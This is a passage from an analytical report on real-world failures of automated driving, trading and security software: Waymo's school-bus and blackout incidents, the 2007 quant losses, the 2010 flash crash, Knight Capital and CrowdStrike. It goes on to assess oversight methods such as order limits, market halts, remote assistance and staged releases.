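| Flooded road, April 2026 | Priority | Possibly recognition of depth | Inference from Waymo's filing |
| Police hand signal, May 2026 | Recognition, lost over time | Possibly prediction of hidden traffic | Stated by Waymo |
| Uber, 2018 | Prediction | Recognition; delayed braking | NTSB investigation |
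| Cruise, 2023 | Behaviour after the first error | Recognition of the impact and the woman | Exponent's analysis of the logs |

The remedy likely to work depends on the type of failure. More training examples of cones and closure signs can improve recognition, but they wouldn't have helped the Uber software much while it kept discarding a pedestrian's past positions. A priority failure needs a change to the planner's rules or penalties, and engineers must check that the change doesn't make the car stop unnecessarily for puddles.

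Engineers can improve how a car behaves after an error without foreseeing the error itself. A car among cones and road workers can slow down and request help, even if nobody knows why it failed to recognise the closure. Waymo's June remedy included this kind of response. But the software still has to detect that something is wrong, and no single response is safe everywhere. Staying still would have spared the woman in San Francisco further injury, but stopping in a fast freeway lane may cause a crash.

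## Incident reports on markets and security software

Most of the best-documented failures of automated trading and security software involve fixed rules rather than learned models. They show how automation behaves when conditions change, but they are weak evidence about machine learning.

| Incident | What acted | Was it learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Share funds, August 2007 | Trading models at many funds | Partly: funds fitted statistical rules to past data but kept the details secret |
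| Flash crash, May 6, 2010 | An execution algorithm | No |
| Knight Capital, August 1, 2012 | An order router | No |
| CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024 | A detection rule | No, though the same product contains learned models |
| Microsoft mail filter, April 2025 | A spam classifier | Yes |
| Quantitative funds, summers of 2025 and 2026 | Trading models at many funds | Unknown mixture |

Market incidents are also harder to reconstruct than car crashes. One car's log can cover most of a collision, but a market disturbance involves orders from many firms, and usually only regulators can demand the firms' records.

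### Similar funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful computer-driven hedge funds reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far. Most were "market-neutral", meaning they bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so that gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would cancel out.

Without access to the funds' records, Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of this kind. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better:

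$$w_i = -\frac{1}{N}\,(R_i - R_m).$$

Here $w_i$ is the position in share $i$, $N$ is the number of shares, $R_i$ is the share's return on the previous day and $R_m$ is the average return. The strategy's own average return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, partly because more funds were competing for the same profits. Funds could make up for this by borrowing. To earn what it had earned in 1998, the strategy would have needed positions worth almost nine times its capital in 2007. These are the simulated returns with positions worth eight times capital:

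| August 2007 | Simulated fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.0% | +2.4% |
| Tuesday 7 | −4.6% | +0.6% |
| Wednesday 8 | −11.3% | +1.4% |
| Thursday 9 | −11.4% | −3.0% |
| Friday 10 | +23.7% | 0.0% |

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund closed its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases raised the prices of shares they had bet against. Those funds lost money and cut their own positions, which pushed prices further in the same directions.

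Borrowing makes this spiral stronger. Suppose a group of identical funds has \$100 million of capital and \$800 million of positions in total. If the group loses \$10 million, it must close \$80 million of positions to return to eight times its remaining capital. If closing them moves prices enough to cost the group more than 12.5 cents per dollar closed, the second loss is larger than the first. If its positions were worth only twice its capital, the losses would grow only if that cost exceeded 50 cents per dollar.

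The rebound on Friday is the best evidence for a forced sale. If the strategies had stopped working, we would not expect prices to swing back. The daily returns of a simulated fund that held its positions all week add up to a loss of only 1.7%, compared with about 14% for one that halved its positions on Thursday evening.

The funds held similar positions because they had searched the same historical data with similar methods, and many used the same commercial risk models. Khandani and Lo show that the losses needn't mean the forecasts were wrong by imagining funds that buy shares with odd identification numbers and bet against those with even ones. The rule has no predictive value, but if many funds follow it and a large one closes its positions, all the others lose money. They fault the funds' risk models, which estimated danger from past price movements and ignored the danger the funds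 created. Past data would have given little warning. In August 1998, when a crisis hit bond-trading funds, the simulated strategy showed almost no sign of stress, possibly because fewer funds used such strategies then and they borrowed less.

In a second paper under the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades and found signs that the selling had begun in July, followed by a burst from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on August 1 and a longer one from the opening on August 6 until 1:00 p.m. The earlier simulation had shown a gain for August 6 because it used only closing prices. The trades also suggest that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell began withdrawing money on August 8, leaving fewer buyers for what the funds had to sell. This evidence is all indirect, and neither paper identifies the first seller.

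### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, then recovered much of the loss within minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, jointly investigated the fall. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* presents their final findings, published that September.

The findings focus on one investor's sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) puts their value at \$4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor chose an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The algorithm finished selling within 20 minutes. The regulators noted that the same investor had earlier taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using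 both manual trading and algorithms that considered price and time.

| Time on May 6 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%, and high-frequency traders sell contracts they have just bought |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rise by only about 200 |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price begins to recover |
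| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes |

High-frequency traders use fast programs that rarely hold anything for long. On May 6 they rapidly traded the same contracts among themselves, which raised the volume without adding any lasting demand. The algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

Suppose other trading amounts to $v$ contracts a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells creates $m$ contracts of volume, counting the sale itself. The algorithm's steady selling rate $s$ is then

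$$s = 0.09\,(v + m s) \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{0.09\,v}{1 - 0.09\,m}.$$

If each contract changes hands once ($m = 1$), the algorithm sells at about 10% of the rate of other trading. This rises to 16% at $m = 5$ and 90% at $m = 10$. Above $m = 11$ there is no steady rate, so the selling keeps accelerating. These values of $m$ are only illustrative. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the regulators' lesson that high volume isn't a reliable sign of liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price.

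CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, disputed the emphasis on this one order. It said the order made up less than 9% of the volume while the algorithm was running, and that more than half of the contracts were sold while the price was rising. The second point fits the regulators' figures, which show the algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. But those sales came when buyers were scarce, so even a small share of the volume could have had a large effect.

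The role of the high-frequency traders is also contested. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records that identify each trader's orders on May 6 and the three days before. In a 2014 revision, they concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. In the summary of the version published in 2017, they emphasise that the high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. The two statements are compatible, because a way of trading that did little harm on the three previous days could do more on May 6, when a large seller was in the market.

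In 2015, American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with trying to push the price down by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. The CFTC said his orders had contributed to the imbalance on May 6, 2010, but his main program had stopped shortly before the steepest part of the fall, so it is unclear how much difference he made.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

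The Knight Capital failure of August 1, 2012 involved one firm and is much better documented. Knight was a brokerage whose trading made up about a tenth of the total in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the failure back to 2003:

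1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and didn't retest the old function.
3. In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
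4. On August 1, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about \$3.5 billion of unwanted shares and short positions worth another \$3.15 billion, and it lost more than \$460 million.

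Although the code was written by hand, its failure resembles concept drift. The flag now called for a different response, but one server still gave the old one. The missing counter had also broken the control loop, because SMARS no longer measured the result of its own actions. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to SMARS.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a \$2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could stop the orders.

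Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but this made things worse because incoming orders started Power Peg on those servers too. Reverting to an earlier version is safe only if that version still suits the inputs, and orders carrying the reused flag were still arriving.

The accident also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. The SEC also criticised Knight's response to an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of the firm's trading desks generated quotes from leftover test data and lost nearly \$7.5 million. Knight corrected that system without checking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

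### Quantitative fund losses in 2025 and 2026

The causes of more recent losses, at funds that may use machine learning, are less certain. In the summer of 2025, quantitative stock funds slowly declined while American shares rose by about 8%. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) looked for the cause by comparing the returns of different types of share. Shares in profitable companies did poorly, and heavily shorted shares, which many investors had bet against, did well. Both movements would hurt a typical quantitative fund.

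A standard risk model adds up the separate effects of a share's characteristics, but MSCI also found that some combinations had a larger effect than this sum. For example, heavily shorted shares that were also volatile rose by more, so a fund that had bet against them would have lost more than its model predicted. Similarly, in the robot experiments, two changes together caused more failures than either alone would suggest.

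Crowding might explain these losses, but the evidence is weaker than for 2007. When many funds hold the same shares, the prices of those shares tend to move together. MSCI found that they did so less over the summer, as would happen if funds were reducing shared positions. However, MSCI's measure covers the previous 63 trading days, and the tariff turmoil of early April dropped out of that window in the first half of July. That could have lowered the figure without anyone selling. MSCI sells measures of crowding, and it didn't have the funds' holdings.

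The 2025 recovery was also smaller. In Khandani and Lo's simulation, the strategy regained about 86% of its three-day loss in one day, before accounting for borrowing. In the last week of July 2025, funds recovered about 30% of that month's losses, according to Morgan Stanley figures in Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025). This makes it more plausible that investors' tastes simply changed and the models' forecasts were wrong for a while.

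A year later, in July 2026, the journalists Mackenzie and Cooper reported that the average gain of computer-driven funds for the year had shrunk from 14.4% on June 22 to 10.8%, a fall of about 3% in the funds' value. Goldman Sachs traced the losses to bets against some of the most crowded parts of the market. Shares in chipmakers had been volatile, and heavy borrowing by private investors in South Korea made many of the price swings larger. The losses extended beyond automated trading. Hedgeweek's *Crowded AI trades hit hedge funds as quant and stockpickers cut risk* reports that funds whose managers pick shares themselves lost an average of 2.2%.

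None of these accounts separates funds that use machine learning from funds that use simpler models, or describes what any one model did. So they can't show whether machine learning made the losses larger or smaller.

### CrowdStrike's 21st field

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside a computer's operating system. On July 19, 2024, one of its updates sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The software contains learned models, but CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a separate component that applies detection rules written by staff.

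In February 2024, CrowdStrike had added a new template for such rules. The template had 21 input fields, but the program that applied the rules received only 20 values. This caused no problems for months because every rule built on the template accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. One of the rules released on July 19 checked that field for a specific value. When the program tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

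CrowdStrike had tested the template, but its 12 automated test cases also accepted anything in the last field. A separate checking program approved the July rules because it too assumed that the template would receive 21 values. The earlier rules had worked on customers' computers, but none of them used the last field, so no number of successful runs would have tested it.

The learned models are part of full software releases, which go through extensive testing, including Microsoft's certification. Rule files reached customers faster because they have to keep up with new attacks, and CrowdStrike released this one without first trying it on a small group of customers.

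### A spam filter that misjudged Gmail

In April 2025, Microsoft notified customers that a machine-learning model protecting its Exchange Online email service had wrongly marked messages from Gmail accounts as spam. Microsoft explained that the messages resembled those used in spam attacks. Earlier that month, it had reported the same kind of error with emails from Adobe.

This kind of error is hard to avoid when attackers adapt. Spammers send messages through well-known services, or imitate them, because recipients trust those services. As this becomes more common, a message's appearance becomes a less reliable guide to whether it is harmless. A model trained on recent attacks may then reject genuine mail from the same services.

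The notices don't give the false-positive rate, so it's unclear whether the filter was worse than a hand-written one. Most misfiled messages can be recovered, so they do much less direct harm than a computer that won't start. But people's reactions to false alarms can cause further harm. That April, the security company ANY.RUN said that Microsoft's Defender software had wrongly flagged links to Adobe documents. Worried users uploaded the documents to ANY.RUN's free scanning service, where other people could read them, and exposed more than a thousand confidential files.

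Correcting a learned filter also differs from correcting a rule. CrowdStrike's engineers could identify the faulty field and block any rule that used it, but a spam model has no single faulty field. Changing the model to accept more Gmail messages may let through some similar spam.

### Crowding, feedback and simultaneous updates

The spirals of 2007 and 2010 have the same mathematical form. If each round of selling causes another that is $g$ times as large, the original effect grows by a factor of

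$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}, \qquad g < 1.$$

In the example of the borrowing funds, $g$ is the ratio of positions to capital times the loss per dollar closed. In the flash crash model, $g$ is $0.09\,m$. The effect grows by a quarter when $g$ is 0.2 and tenfold when $g$ is 0.9.

Crowding raises $g$, because funds with the same positions all lose when any of them sells. A single fund can't detect crowding from its own code or a backtest. Learned traders could become crowded by training on the same prices, even if nobody copies a rival.

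Simultaneous updates cause a different problem, which is that many machines can fail at once. Suppose each of 8 million computers fails independently on one day in 1,000. About 8,000 fail every day, and support staff can plan for that. If instead all 8 million receive the same faulty update once in 1,000 days, the average number of failures is the same, but they all happen on one day. Microsoft's mail filter has a similar weakness, because one model can misjudge mail for many organisations at once.

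A central update channel can also deliver a correction quickly, but only to systems that can still receive it. CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It had replaced the file by 05:27, according to its *Tech Alert* (2024). Computers that came online after that were safe, but many that had already crashed couldn't stay on long enough to download the new file, so staff had to repair them by hand.

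## Oversight methods and how well they have worked

People who deploy learned control systems seldom rely on the controller alone. They add fixed limits, staff who can help, and procedures for installing updates, and in some industries a regulator can restrict what the system does. Evidence of how well these methods work comes from company filings, investigations and a few statistical studies. It includes more failures than successes, because a limit that stops a bad order doesn't make the news, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

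| Method | Acts within | What triggers it | Information it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit | Microseconds to seconds | A measured quantity crosses a preset threshold | The system's own orders, speed or position, and a sensible threshold |
| Human help during operation | Seconds to minutes | The system is uncertain, or an alarm goes off | Enough of the scene for a person to judge it |
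| Staged release and rollback | Hours to weeks | A new version, or worse results after installing one | How the old and new versions handle the same situations |
| Restriction by a regulator | Days to years | Incidents that someone reports | What happened, how often and in which conditions |

### Limits on orders

Trading has the most detailed rules on automatic limits. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach an exchange if they look erroneous or would take a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold. The limits in RTS 6, a set of EU technical standards that has applied since 2018, include a permitted price range, a maximum value and volume for each order, and a maximum number of messages. A firm must also disable a strategy after a set number of repetitions until a member of staff switches it back on.

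These checks use the firm's own orders and positions and a recent price. They make no forecasts, so a change of market regime can't cause the forecasting errors it causes in a learned model, although a threshold that suited calm markets may be wrong in a crisis. Each limit also restricts only the quantity it measures. If a faulty algorithm buys \$2,000 of shares 100 times a second, every order passes a \$1 million limit on order size, and after a minute the firm owns \$12 million of shares. A \$5 million limit on the total position would stop the algorithm after 25 seconds, but only if the firm had connected the limit to its order system, which Knight Capital had not done.

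RTS 6 also requires alerts to reach staff within five seconds of a problem, by which time this algorithm would have sent another 500 orders. Firms must therefore have a kill switch that cancels all outstanding orders. The switch doesn't undo completed trades, so if it acts after an algorithm has bought \$50 million of shares but before it has sold the offsetting futures, the firm is left with an unmanaged \$50 million bet on a rising market.

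### Whether market halts calm trading

Exchanges impose limits on all traders. For most of the trading day in the US, price bands keep a large company's shares within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close halts all share trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall halts it for another 15. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

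The pause is meant to give traders time to reconsider, but they may rush to sell before it starts, which economists call the magnet effect. For example, a fund that must raise cash today might get a price 0.5% better on average by waiting. But if the market halts first, the fund misses its deadline, which costs it 10% of the sale. It should therefore wait only while the chance of a halt is below about 5%. As prices fall towards the threshold, that chance rises, so the fund sells, which pushes prices closer to the halt and can lead other funds to sell for the same reason.

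Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in a theoretical model that traders who expect a halt may bring their orders forward, which makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about market-wide halts in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. The evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, found that Taiwanese share prices accelerated as they neared the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit, where selling would be the concern. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased after single-share pauses on Nasdaq. But the pauses did help prices reflect new information, which is arguably a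 better reason to have them than calming trading.

China's experience in January 2016 looks like a magnet effect. A new rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On January 7, the market fell 5% in the first 15 minutes, reopened after the halt, and reached the 7% limit almost immediately. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four days of trading. The first two American thresholds, 7% and 13%, are further apart, and in March 2020 the market reached 7% on four days but never 13%. The wider gap may have helped, but the two countries differ in too many other ways to be sure.

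Price bands on individual shares can also interfere with one another. On August 24, 2015, American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds. Traders who normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds can't easily do so when trading in some of those shares is paused.

### Stopping a car or cutting a connection

A market halt works because everyone stops together, but a car stops among vehicles that are still moving, so the safest automatic limits for a car tend to be ones that slow it down. On January 23, 2026, a girl ran in front of a Waymo car from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, too suddenly for a remote worker to have reacted in time. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that the car detected her at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6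 mph before hitting her. She had minor injuries.

Waymo also says that its model of a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. That comparison starts from the same situation, including the speed of 17 mph. NHTSA is asking how the car should behave near a school at drop-off time. A lower speed limit there would have slowed the car before the girl was visible.

For an intrusion detector, stopping could mean switching it off, which exposes the network, or having it block anything suspicious, which cuts off legitimate users. At Microsoft's stated precision of 99%, about 10 of every 1,000 automatic isolations would hit a device with no intruder on it, which matters far more for a hospital server than for a spare laptop. An operator can exempt critical machines or cap the number of isolations per hour. The cap would limit the damage from a faulty model, but it would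 also limit the response to a fast-spreading attack.

### How remote assistance works

When a driverless car's software can't determine what to do, it can request remote assistance from a person elsewhere. Waymo says its assistants "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle" (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Only a US-based team that deals with crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car. By contrast, Tesla's staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

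Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week. These figures support the claim that nobody steers the cars remotely. At an average speed of 15 mph, roughly 1,600 cars would be in motion at any moment, or 23 for each assistant. But the figures don't show how often cars need help. If assistants were busy all the time and each question took 30 seconds, they could answer one for every 2.8 miles of driving. The actual rate must be lower, but only the company knows what it is.

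Companies defend remote assistance on the grounds that the car still does all the driving and can reject advice that conflicts with its sensor data. If the connection fails, many cars will try to pull over. Waymo also checks its assistants' driving and criminal records and tests them for drugs. A person who supplies one missing fact, such as whether a road is closed, can plausibly resolve a recognition failure that would take engineers months to remove. This depends on the car detecting its own uncertainty and on someone being free to answer and answering correctly.

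### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its red lights or stop arm, and to remain stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped and then drove on too early. In its December 2025 recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traced this to a software release dated August 20. The company had earlier programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses, and this rule had caused no such trouble until the August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software in some cars wrongly determined that they were obstructing the school bus, and the cars moved off to get out of its way.

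One of these incidents, in Georgia, led to a federal investigation that October. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, passing the crossing arm on the side where students were getting off and then the stop arm on the other side.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and sent a software fix to the whole fleet between November 5 and 17. On December 10, the company filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. It knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, all before November 15, and no collisions.

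The passings continued after Waymo issued a software update, with five in November, according to the Austin school district (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Some of those cars may not yet have received the update. But in late January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* counted at least four violations since the update. By then, Austin had documented 23 passings in the school year and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, Blad reports. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, but Waymo declined.

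The passing on January 12, 2026 had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another driver went past. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. A driver behind it followed.

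A slow connection and the lack of an American driving licence, both raised in Markey's report as possible explanations, seem unlikely to account for the wrong answer. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's staff without US licences work overseas. The bus was showing its signals throughout, so a delay of a fraction of a second wouldn't have hidden them. Investigators haven't yet published what the assistant could see.

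The car's ability to reject bad advice didn't help here, and it probably can't help much when the advice concerns the thing the car is unsure of. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 70%, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. If an assistant answers "no", the chance falls to about 4.5% by Bayes' theorem. If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should wait until the chance falls below 1%, which would take a second opinion or a clearer view. A car that follows the more probable answer will pass the bus. The 4.5% is also optimistic, because a view that confuses the software may confuse a person too.

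Waymo says its cars do better around school buses than human drivers do, and mentions that Austin used to record more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. That would be about 5,000 in half a school year, compared with 23 for Waymo. The rates would be equal if Waymo's cars made up about 0.5% of the traffic that meets the district's buses, but nobody has published that share. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimated that the cars were perhaps ten times worse than people.

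On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 of Waymo's vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents came after November 2025, when every car already had the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The correction may have worked as Waymo designed it to, since it dealt with cars whose software classified them as being in the way, and the January 12 car had a different problem.

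Waymo has responded that it has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is fairly good evidence of improvement, because Austin alone had been recording about one school bus passing a week. But Waymo chose the start date, the period includes the summer holidays, and the count leaves out any violations that nobody caught. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relied on bystanders.

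### The San Francisco blackout

The January 12 incident involved one wrong answer from one assistant, but during the power cut of December 20, 2025, the assistants couldn't answer fast enough. Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service. Traffic lights began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. The sun had just set, which may have made dark lights harder to identify, though Waymo doesn't give this as a cause. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55.

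Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The city's account is more critical. The county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. The authority also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. If only 829 were in the area, that figure can't be right, and the authority probably counted stops as cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk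 in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive to have the cars removed.

A staffing level that looks generous can fail like this. Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants, and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the assistants can handle 40 questions a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends one question an hour, which makes about 13 a minute across the fleet. If the cars send questions independently, the chance of more than 40 in any given minute is about one in a billion.

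A blackout gives all the cars the same reason to ask. Suppose each now sends a question after every 15 minutes of driving. That would be 53 a minute, more than the assistants can handle, so a queue forms. It doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car asks nothing new. With $N$ cars, $Z$ minutes of driving between questions and a capacity of $C$ answers a minute, the average time a car stands still settles at

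$$R = \frac{N}{C} - Z = \frac{800}{40} - 15 = 5 \text{ minutes}.$$

At any moment, 200 cars are stopped in the road. If confusing scenes raise the time per answer from 30 to 45 seconds, capacity drops to about 27 answers a minute, the wait triples to 15 minutes and half the fleet is stopped. And if waiting cars block one another, as they did in San Francisco, a car may still be stuck after it gets an answer. Smith suspected at the time that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests had lengthened the delays, since some cars have to move before others can.

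In the example, taking 200 cars off the road early would remove most of the queue, and so would halving the number of questions. Waymo has made changes aimed at both. Staff now get an alert when questions about dead traffic lights surge, so they can act sooner. They can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the context to cross dark intersections with fewer questions. The confirmation requests had worked in smaller outages. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced them out of caution in its early days and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet.

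Asking for confirmation less often also carries a risk, because a car will sometimes misjudge whether a traffic light is out. Nobody outside Waymo can tell how many of these errors the confirmations used to catch. An earthquake could also cut the mobile network, and then remote assistants could not help, however many there were. Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators should demand some proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Waymo says in its filing that the blackout raised no safety issue that the commission's rulemaking needs to address.

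### What the companies would not tell Senator Markey

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the findings on March 31. All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need remote assistance.

Waymo disclosed that half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. No other company used assistants abroad. The average one-way delay between car and assistant ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and was 150 for Waymo's American staff and 250 for its overseas staff. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. No such threshold exists for remote assistance, and a delay of a quarter of a second matters much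 less when answering a question about a parked bus than when steering.

Markey argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. The rate of help alone wouldn't settle that, because a company could lower it by making its cars less cautious. It would be more useful alongside the waiting times, the share of wrong answers, and how many cars can ask at once before waits become long. Those figures would let an outsider do the queue calculation with real numbers. Waymo has tended to withhold such data. At a state hearing in January, it claimed that its data on the blackout stoppages was confidential, then released it three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars, although it had published worldwide totals for both in February.

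Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance, which no federal standard currently covers.

Human help in the other two domains has the same weakness when many requests share a cause. A burst of false alarms from new software delays a security team much as the dark traffic lights delayed Waymo's assistants. In a market crash, all of a trading firm's strategies may breach a limit within the same minute, and staff then have to decide which to restart while facing them all at once. Trading firms can at least stop sending orders while they wait, which is a tolerable default.

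### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, an operator sends an update to a small part of the fleet or network and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. This works well for faults that appear immediately but much less well for rare ones, such as the school-bus fault. Waymo's August 20 release took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, in mid-September. The first event that Waymo later connected with the fault came after that, on September 22.

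The fleet received the 12 citations over about seven weeks, or roughly 1.6 a week. At that rate, if a hypothetical 5% of the cars had run the new software for four weeks, the expected number of citations would have been 0.33, with about a 28% chance of at least one. Engineers are more likely to find a problem if they search the logs for near misses instead of waiting for citations, but they have to know what to search for.

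Comparing the new version with the old one on the same situations requires fewer incidents. This is easiest for a detector, because both models can score the same live traffic while only one acts. In a car, a second planner can run without controlling the vehicle, which shows where the two planners disagree but not what would have happened if the second had been in control. RTS 6 requires trading firms to introduce an algorithm under preset limits on the number of instruments and exchanges, the size of its orders and its total position. These limits cap the loss from a fault but leave the algorithm's behaviour at full size untested.

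If the new version is worse, the operator can go back to the old one. According to Waymo's recall report, the school-bus behaviour appeared only with the August release, so the previous version should have been free of it. Waymo instead wrote a correction, which reached the last car eight weeks after the first known event. Going back would have been faster but would have removed every other improvement since August. The report doesn't mention whether Waymo considered it. An older detector may lack the defence against a recent attack. In trading, an older algorithm starts with whatever positions the newer one has built up. Knight made its losses worse when it tried to roll back.

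Corrections can also overshoot. Some of Waymo's earlier cars stopped in traffic for small puddles, and SFist guesses that the company's attempt to fix this caused later cars to slow down for deep water without stopping. Waymo hasn't confirmed this. A staged release in a dry month would have shown that the puddle problem was gone, but not that the cars now failed to stop for deep water.

Delay does the most harm in security, where an attack may spread while an update waits. Suppose a new attack has compromised 100 machines when the detection rule against it is ready, and the number doubles every six hours. Holding the rule back from most customers for a day leads to about 1,500 more victims, compared with about 12 if it is held back for an hour. Suppose also that the rule would go to 8 million machines, and that one rule in 1,000 crashes every machine that receives it. Releasing a rule to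 all of them at once then causes 8,000 crashes on average. Testing the rule on a small group of machines for an hour would catch nearly all faults of this kind, which justifies the 12 additional victims. The fault in CrowdStrike's update would have shown up well within that hour. A rule that slowly floods analysts with false alarms would need a longer trial, and for an attack that doubles every few minutes even an hour may be too long.

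### What regulators can do

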